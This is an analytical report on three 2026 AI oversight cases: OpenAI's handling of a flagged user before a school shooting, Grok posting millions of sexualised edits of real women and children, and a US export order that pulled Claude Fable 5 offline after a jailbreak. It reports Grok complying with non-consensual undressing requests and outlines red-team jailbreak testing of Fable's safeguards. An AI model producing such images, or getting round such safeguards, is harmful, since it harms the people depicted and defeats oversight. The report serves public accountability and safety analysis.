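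Police records are a more independent source of evidence. Suppose that, among flagged users whose homes the police have already visited over guns and mental health, one in 1,000 is a real attacker. A single reviewer's referrals from that group would then be right 9% of the time, or 50% of the time if the rate were one in 100. But OpenAI's reviewers cannot search police files, and the police do not learn of a case until OpenAI has decided to refer it.

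OpenAI could address this by referring more cases to a police unit that checks its records before anyone visits a user's home. Fewer harmless users would get a frightening visit, but the police would receive private conversations from many more harmless users.

Attackers are rare, which is a good reason not to report every user the software flags. It is a weaker defence of the decision about Van Rootselaar, because a case that a dozen employees debated had presumably already passed several filters. A user in such a case should be much more likely to be dangerous than the average flagged user.

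### Privacy and the example of child-abuse images

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would not want Google to monitor their emails and report on them, and that chatbot conversations are not significantly different. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that mandatory reporting would increase existing worries about how much sensitive information these companies collect. Futurism raised the possibility of deliberate abuse, in which somebody could impersonate another person, type violent threats into ChatGPT and get the police to raid the victim's home.

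The main reply is that OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read the flagged ones. Its employees had read Van Rootselaar's messages, so reporting her would have required no new surveillance. But a law that punished companies for missing threats and not for reporting harmless users would give them good reason to scan more widely and report anything doubtful.

The law on images of child sexual abuse deals with part of this problem. In the United States, an online service that learns of apparent child-abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that makes the reports available to police. Neither this law nor Canada's reporting law for internet services, in force since 2011, requires companies to search for such material. Requiring reports but not searches limits the pressure for surveillance, although a company can then avoid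 having anything to report by choosing not to search.

Such a duty would be harder to write for threats of violence. An image of child abuse is itself evidence of a crime, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. Violent writing is usually legal, and the same words could come from an attacker, a novelist or a frightened pupil. A legislature would have to define how much suspicion triggers the duty, the same judgement OpenAI's employees disagreed about. The clearing house may be easier to copy, and it could sort reports from many chatbot companies before they reach local police.

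### Bill C-34 and the lawsuits

Canada's government introduced an online safety bill, C-34, on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The bill had not passed its second reading in the House of Commons by late September. British Columbia also wants the federal Criminal Code changed to make AI companies accountable, but the justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to them.

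Families, survivors, the province and the school district have sued OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters. In September, OpenAI asked the court to send the cases to Canada because key witnesses, including police officers, mental health workers and school officials, are there and a California court cannot compel them to testify (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises the motion). With their testimony, a trial could examine what the police and health services did with their own warnings as well as what OpenAI did.

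In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), it argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech and that it had no duty to tell the police. One plaintiff, a victim's husband, had relied on psychotherapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

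California's Supreme Court established that duty in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and released him, and he later killed her. State law now limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. Even if a court extended the duty to chatbots, the plaintiffs might struggle to meet this condition, since OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

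On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked the court to keep the conversations secret, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The province and the school district had said the full record contained more than 29,000 messages. On 17 December, Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to Canada.

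## Grok's sexualised images and the regulators of several countries

The harm from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, happened in public, whereas the police in British Columbia did not know what Van Rootselaar had typed into ChatGPT. From late December 2025, Grok altered photographs of real women and children on request, putting them in bikinis or sexual poses, and posted the results on the social network X. Authorities in several countries had some power over X or Grok, and many acted within about two weeks. The British and European investigations that began in January 2026 were still open in the autumn.

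Grok has its own account on X. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress her, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. xAI developed Grok and also owned X, which deployed it, so no separate company stood between the model and the public.

### How many images, and who counted them

Requests jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. For the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. They found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection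 by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, arrived at a higher figure. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok made 4.6 million images over 11 days. The center examined a random sample of 20,000 of them and found that about 65% were sexualised, which scales up to 3 million images of men, women and children. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000, though sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

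The research group AI Forensics made a third count, covering the first days of the surge. It studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the share in the Center's sample, but AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and included 18-year-olds.

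None of these figures is a count of crimes. The Center classed pictures of people in swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Some users were presumably editing pictures of themselves. However, all three counts left out images people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

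All three groups worked from public posts and had no right to see X's records. Cruise's regulators had depended on one company's video, but anyone with enough computing power could check what Grok was posting. This kind of observation is still vulnerable to lawsuits. Musk sued the Center in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending when the Center published its Grok figures.

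### Who acted in the first seven weeks

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Asked X to explain itself by 9 January |
| Week of 5 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its records on Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 8 January | X | Limited image requests to Grok's account to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
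| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation |
| 14 January | X | Announced that Grok's account would no longer undress real people |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |
| 3 February | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator | Opened an investigation of X and xAI |
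| 17 February | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry into X under EU privacy law |

The national blocks ended first. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after X promised safeguards. In California, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed up on 16 January with a letter demanding that xAI stop making and distributing the images. Such a letter threatens a lawsuit but cannot by itself force a company to comply.

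Ofcom's case is still open, but in October the regulator narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It set aside X's duties to children without making any findings on them. Ofcom had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X meant to be behind an age gate, and X fixed this immediately. That is the clearest example of a regulator changing X's behaviour, but the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

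The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called the case a stress test for the law. Vergnolle also notes that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less. The Commission therefore has to weigh a dispute with another government as well as the evidence about X.

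### What X changed and when

X took the first step that had a measurable effect. On 8 January, eight days after the surge began, it limited Grok's image-making to paying users, and Conger and colleagues found that the number of images fell significantly. No country had yet blocked Grok, and no regulator in the table had opened a formal investigation. Ofcom and the Commission had both contacted X that week and may have influenced its decision, but X did not say so.

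Although Ofcom acted quickly, Grok posted about 600,000 sexualised images of women between the regulator's first contact on 5 January and X's limit on 8 January, assuming the average rate of 200,000 a day in the New York Times estimate.

According to the technology site TechSpot, the limit stopped free users only when they replied publicly to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing on a picture in X's app, and Grok's standalone app had not changed. X argued that limiting the tool to subscribers would help it hold abusers accountable, which could reduce abuse but probably not eliminate it.

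X went further on 14 January, announcing that nobody, including paying users, could use Grok's account to edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. In *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, Kurtenbach (2026) reported that the next day the Associated Press found the "Edit image" button on X still working for free users. A week later, according to Conger and colleagues, Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

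To test whether Grok still produced such images, nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Many of the prompts stated that the person had not consented or had suffered abuse. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few prompts, the drop could be due to chance. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so xAI could presumably have made Grok refuse them too.

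The problem persisted in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and of an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly.

### Records, blocks and fines

The regulators' powers differ most in whether they can cut off access without a court.

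| Overseer | Records | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Can legally require X to answer questions | Must ask a court to order a block | Fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| European Commission | Can require X to answer questions and keep documents | Can seek a temporary block through national authorities and a court, as a last resort | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
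| ICO and Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Can require information about personal data | Can order a company to stop using personal data in a certain way | Fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches |
| California's attorney general | Can issue subpoenas | Can ask a court for an injunction | Can ask a court for penalties |

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within 11 days of the surge. They could act without X's internal records because they could see the images. But a national block only stops access from within that country. Indonesia's block could not prevent someone abroad from asking Grok to undress an Indonesian woman, and it also cut off everyone in Indonesia who used Grok for harmless purposes.

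British law makes blocking much harder. A court may order blocking only where this is proportionate and necessary to prevent significant harm, and Ofcom (2026) said it was unlikely to request such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. Ofcom must also give X its provisional findings and consider the company's reply before it can impose a fine. These safeguards help explain why Ofcom, which opened its case within a week, was still gathering evidence nine months later.

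Fines could matter more in the long run. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the Grok surge. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only one other fine under the Digital Services Act. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it filed to sell shares to the public, according to Clubic. None of the main investigations had ended by then.

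The Commission also had a chance to learn about Grok before anyone was harmed. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their services' risks every year, and to send the Commission a separate report before introducing a feature that could critically affect those risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists this separate report among the duties that X may have breached. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

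Vergnolle argues that X must assess Grok even if X calls it a separate product, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system. This seems right at least for the Grok account that posted the images on X. If the Commission accepts X's silence, other platforms could avoid scrutiny of their riskiest features by leaving them out of their reports.

### What the app stores could have done

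Campaigners called on Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, which the companies could have done without a court order or a hearing. Removal would have prevented new downloads in every country at once, but people who already had the apps could usually have kept them, and both services also run on the web. The stores would probably have influenced xAI mainly through the threat of lost customers, which might have persuaded it to fix Grok properly.

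The European Commission asked Apple and Google how their app stores manage the risk of users downloading "nudify" apps, which remove clothing from photographs. It then sent questions to both app stores, Google Search and Meta on 2 December 2026, the day an EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*.

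In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the EU to go further and make app stores, payment companies and web hosts responsible for checking what they support. They searched 200 websites and found 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They argue that most of the harm happens on small sites that are not subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties.

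Grok doesn't fit that diagnosis, because X is one of the very large platforms that have the strictest duties. Speed is the better argument for involving app stores in a case like Grok's. EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, whereas Shultz and colleagues note that new US and British rules require removal within 48 hours. IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* reports that a Commission official told members of the European Parliament that national authorities can get a specific illegal image taken down within hours. But orders for specific images could not have kept up with a chatbot posting 200,000 a day, so somebody had to change the chatbot itself.

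### Fixes that followed the borders of the law

X announced two restrictions on 14 January. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, it blocked users worldwide from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but it blocked the generation of new images of this kind only where they are illegal, as in the UK.

X restricted the Grok account on X but not the standalone app and website. This closely matches the limits of Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers images that users share with each other or find through a search. The Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person in private, except that the provider must check users' ages if the images are pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok for creating illegal images. From 6 February it was illegal in Britain to ask for an intimate image of somebody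 without their consent, but Ofcom at that point had no power to act against the app that produced it.

The evidence is mixed on whether xAI fixed only what regulators could punish. xAI fixed the public account first, but a company that cared only about its reputation would have done the same, because the images there caused the most outrage and outsiders could count them. On 15 January, the Associated Press found that the editing button on X itself worked, even though Ofcom was already investigating X.

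The images that people could still make were harder for outsiders to see. Nobody outside xAI can count what users generate privately in the app. Tests like Reuters' can show that Grok complies with requests for such images, but not how often people make them. An overseer who judged the problem by the number of public posts would have thought it nearly solved in late January.

Privacy law covers part of what online safety law leaves out. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data whether or not anyone shares the altered version. The ICO is therefore examining both X and xAI, and looking at how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it. It is asking, among other things, whether the companies had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Because their mandates differ, two regulators in one country could examine more of the system than either could alone.

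National oversight was weaker in the United States. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating there with limited government intervention. A law professor told Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, could act against unfair or deceptive practices, but that action by a state was more likely. The Commission did not respond to Reuters' questions. The federal law against AI-generated abusive images could cover full nudity or explicit sex acts, but Reuters had not asked Grok for either, so a picture of a woman in a bikini may have been cruel without clearly breaking that law.

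### Duplicated work or useful insurance

By late February, at least four regulators were asking X about the same pictures, and some of their work was clearly duplicated. Ofcom and the Commission both want to know whether X assessed the risk of illegal images before it let Grok make them, and whether it did enough to reduce that risk. X could mostly answer both regulators with the same internal documents.

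Ofcom said it was in close contact with the ICO. The Commission worked with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which is taking part in the investigation because X has its European base in Ireland, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. These statements show that the regulators were in contact, but not that they exchanged evidence. Ofcom also said that strict rules limit what it can publish during an investigation, so regulators may have shared more than they have disclosed.

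A shared set of questions about X's risk assessments, with Ofcom and the Commission each adding their own, would have saved effort on both sides. They would still have needed separate cases, because Ofcom has to prove a breach of British law and the Commission a breach of EU law, and a decision by one does not bind the other. The Commission's order to preserve documents also helped other regulators, since X could not lawfully destroy records in the EU case that they might later request.

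The opposing argument is that having several regulators protects people better, because the fastest can make up for the slowest. The order of events gives this some support. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok more than two weeks before the Commission opened its case, and X restricted editing worldwide three days after the second block. That restriction also benefited women in countries whose governments had done nothing.

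However, X's announcement also came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and on the same day California opened its own. Because all this happened within a week, nobody can tell which authority persuaded X, or whether bad publicity would have been enough. The first large fall in images came earlier, after the limit of 8 January.

A fast regulator also provides insurance only against harms it can reach. Malaysia could block Grok only for people in Malaysia, and it lifted the block on 23 January. Four days later, Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States began a second round of tests, in which Grok complied with two-thirds of the requests.

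## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

The US government took a widely used AI model offline worldwide about a day after hearing of a fault in it, whereas the main investigations of Grok were still open in the autumn. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched off both models for everybody, three days after releasing them. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and offers Claude models through its cloud service, had told the government about the fault.

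### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The underlying model is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps people attack software as well as repair it. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for protecting important software. It released Fable 5, which has the safeguards, to the public on 9 June.

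Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything suspicious. A second AI model then examines the flagged conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request. Anthropic's apps pass a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tell the user. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its filters would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

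Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from other companies' clouds. An attacker can split a harmful task into many innocent-looking requests, and Anthropic's staff can spot the pattern only if they still have the earlier requests.

### Who tested Fable 5 before its release

Several outside organizations tried to jailbreak Fable, that is, to get around its safeguards with unusual prompts. A universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards against most kinds of cyberattack, while a narrow one works only for a particular task.

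| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body | Fable 5's final safeguards | A partial bypass within hours, which it extended over about two more days but could not make reliable for long tasks |
| Public contest run with the security firm Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private contest run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | No jailbreak in 2,000 attempts |
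| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Several narrow jailbreaks, one of which took five days to adapt to the final safeguards |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No jailbreak in about 20 hours |
| ALICE | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the tests had gaps. Much of the private testing did not use Fable 5 itself. Contestants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AISI was still working on its bypass when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not prevent every jailbreak, so somebody was likely to find a narrow one soon.

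The US government's role is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the government among those who together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites another who said officials knew about the planned release and did not object.

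Both accounts come from Anthropic's side. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) explains that government review before release was voluntary, even under the executive order President Trump had signed a week before the launch. "Approved" may therefore mean little more than that nobody objected.

### How Amazon's warning reached the government

Within two days of the release, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he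 was also worried about other companies' most advanced models.

Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. According to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then called a meeting of top White House officials.

Amazon may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

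Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, hosted its models, and used Mythos to look for flaws in Amazon's own software. A shutdown would hurt Amazon's investment and cloud sales, so the company had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, though this does not show that the danger was serious. The UK AISI had also found a partial bypass, which Anthropic described publicly on release day, and the government did not shut the model down over it. The differences were that Amazon's chief executive could reach the Treasury secretary on the same day and that officials already distrusted Anthropic.

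Much of that distrust arose over access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the administration had approved access for 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might have Chinese links. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Other reports named the South Korean firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

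Semafor, an online news outlet, reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

### The disputed hours of 12 June

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. Eastern Time | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes, by the account of a source at the company |
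| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Both sides agree that before sending the letter, officials asked Anthropic to act, and that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online until the letter arrived. They disagree about when the talks began and how much officials explained.

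One official told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday, trying to get it to withdraw the model. Others told Politico that the export controls were a last resort. David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, wrote on X that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (2026) quotes Sacks as denying any link to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government, including one with the Pentagon.

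The source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Decoder places the 90-minute window after the letter, while Herrera and Nolan, like Axios, place it before. The earlier timing fits better because Anthropic took more than four hours to shut the models down after receiving the letter.

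Neither side's account is complete. In its statement that evening, Anthropic acknowledged that the government had given it spoken evidence of a jailbreak and that it had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the problem before Jassy told the government. So by the end of the day Anthropic knew roughly what worried officials, even if it got no explanation in the first call.

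But the officials' account does not explain why they put so little in writing. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. In a copy seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That describes who might misuse the models, but not what was wrong with Fable's safeguards.

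During the calls, Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could do the same things. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause Fable instead of dismissing the finding. In hindsight, a short voluntary pause would probably have hurt Anthropic less than the 18 days offline did. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi considers the finding trivial but still thinks that Anthropic should have taken the model down, and that the White House deserves some deference when it asserts an emergency.

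### Whether the government's own experts were consulted

It is unclear from the public record whether CAISI reviewed Amazon's finding before the order. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was the job of other parts of the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). If officials first heard of the finding from Jassy on Thursday, CAISI had about a day to review it before the order.

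The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect government networks, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The NSA therefore had reasons to want controls before Amazon's finding, so its support is not evidence that it had assessed that finding.

Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS does not need their agreement to send a letter like the one Anthropic received. The Commerce Department could therefore act alone to stop Fable 5, even though other officials had apparently let its release go ahead three days earlier.

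### Which foreign partners lost access

Anthropic shut Fable 5 down for everyone, but the order covered only people outside the United States and foreigners inside it, such as a French engineer in California on a work visa. It exempted lawful permanent residents (green card holders). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

The UK AISI also lost access, according to thezvi, although it had not finished testing Fable's safeguards when the model was released. Its right to observe the model depended on both Anthropic's cooperation and US export policy. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British people and companies, but the US administration refused. One official called exempting even a close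 ally "completely illogical".

Overseas members of Project Glasswing could no longer use Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software, and they had to wait longer than American members for access to return. On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners, including the international ones.

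### Why an export rule fitted badly

BIS used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

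The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This makes sense for a secret blueprint, because an engineer who has studied it can take the knowledge home. But people who use Fable 5 never receive the model, since they only send text to Anthropic's servers and get text back.

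Rozenshtein explains that the government could have been trying to control three things. The model's weights most clearly count as technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Some of the model's answers might also count if they contained information needed to build something the rules already control, such as software for cyberattacks, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. The remaining possibility is access to the running model, where the legal authority is weakest.

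Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the objections. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. One of the provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. In January the House also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

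The Commerce Department's best reply may be that enough access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with the example of object code, the form of a program that computers run. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

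Lawyers disagree about how weak the government's legal position was. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told *Fortune* that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing that using a model remotely is not an export.

The rule was a poor fit in practice too. It sorted people by nationality, although an American criminal could misuse Fable 5 and a foreign hospital could use it for defence. It also covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass, so Amazon's finding could not justify including that model, though Lutnick's fear of foreign military use could.

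Checking users' nationality would not have solved the problem for Anthropic, because many businesses had built Fable 5 into their own software. National Law Review (2026) pointed out that these businesses would also have to stop their foreign employees and contractors from reaching the model indirectly, for example through a coding tool.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for such cases. California's motor vehicle regulator could ban Waymo from freeways and leave its cars on city streets. A similar power over AI might have let officials give Anthropic a few days to block the technique and take Fable offline only if the company failed.

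### What the later tests found

The most detailed results come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. If a Chinese model could already do this, keeping Fable 5 from the Chinese military did not protect against what Amazon had demonstrated.

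Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic had shown her Amazon's report, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, but the letter is weaker evidence about the report's finding because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

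The best argument for the government is that the safeguards had failed, regardless of what Fable 5 produced that time. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Weaker models can find flaws like these, so the results cannot show whether the same technique would have unlocked Fable's more dangerous skills. Thezvi doubts that it would, and proposed testing this by giving people real software with an unpatched flaw that only Mythos has been able to find and exploit. The test would show whether the technique gets them further with Fable 5 than with weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

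Anthropic then trained a new classifier, an AI filter, to block the technique and reported that it did so in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9%, which Anthropic's own post does not claim. A high block rate against one known technique is weak evidence that the filter would stop techniques nobody has tried yet. The new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

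The new filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. A user may therefore get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. This design makes sense if the aim is to withhold only what Fable 5 alone can do, but it suggests that the fix removed very little risk.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI's opinion applied to the old safeguards, it undercuts the reason for the shutdown. But this is Anthropic's summary of that opinion, and CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

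### Scoring the finding on a severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

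The scale adds up scores on four criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond their existing tools | Zero on Anthropic's tests, because weaker models did the same |
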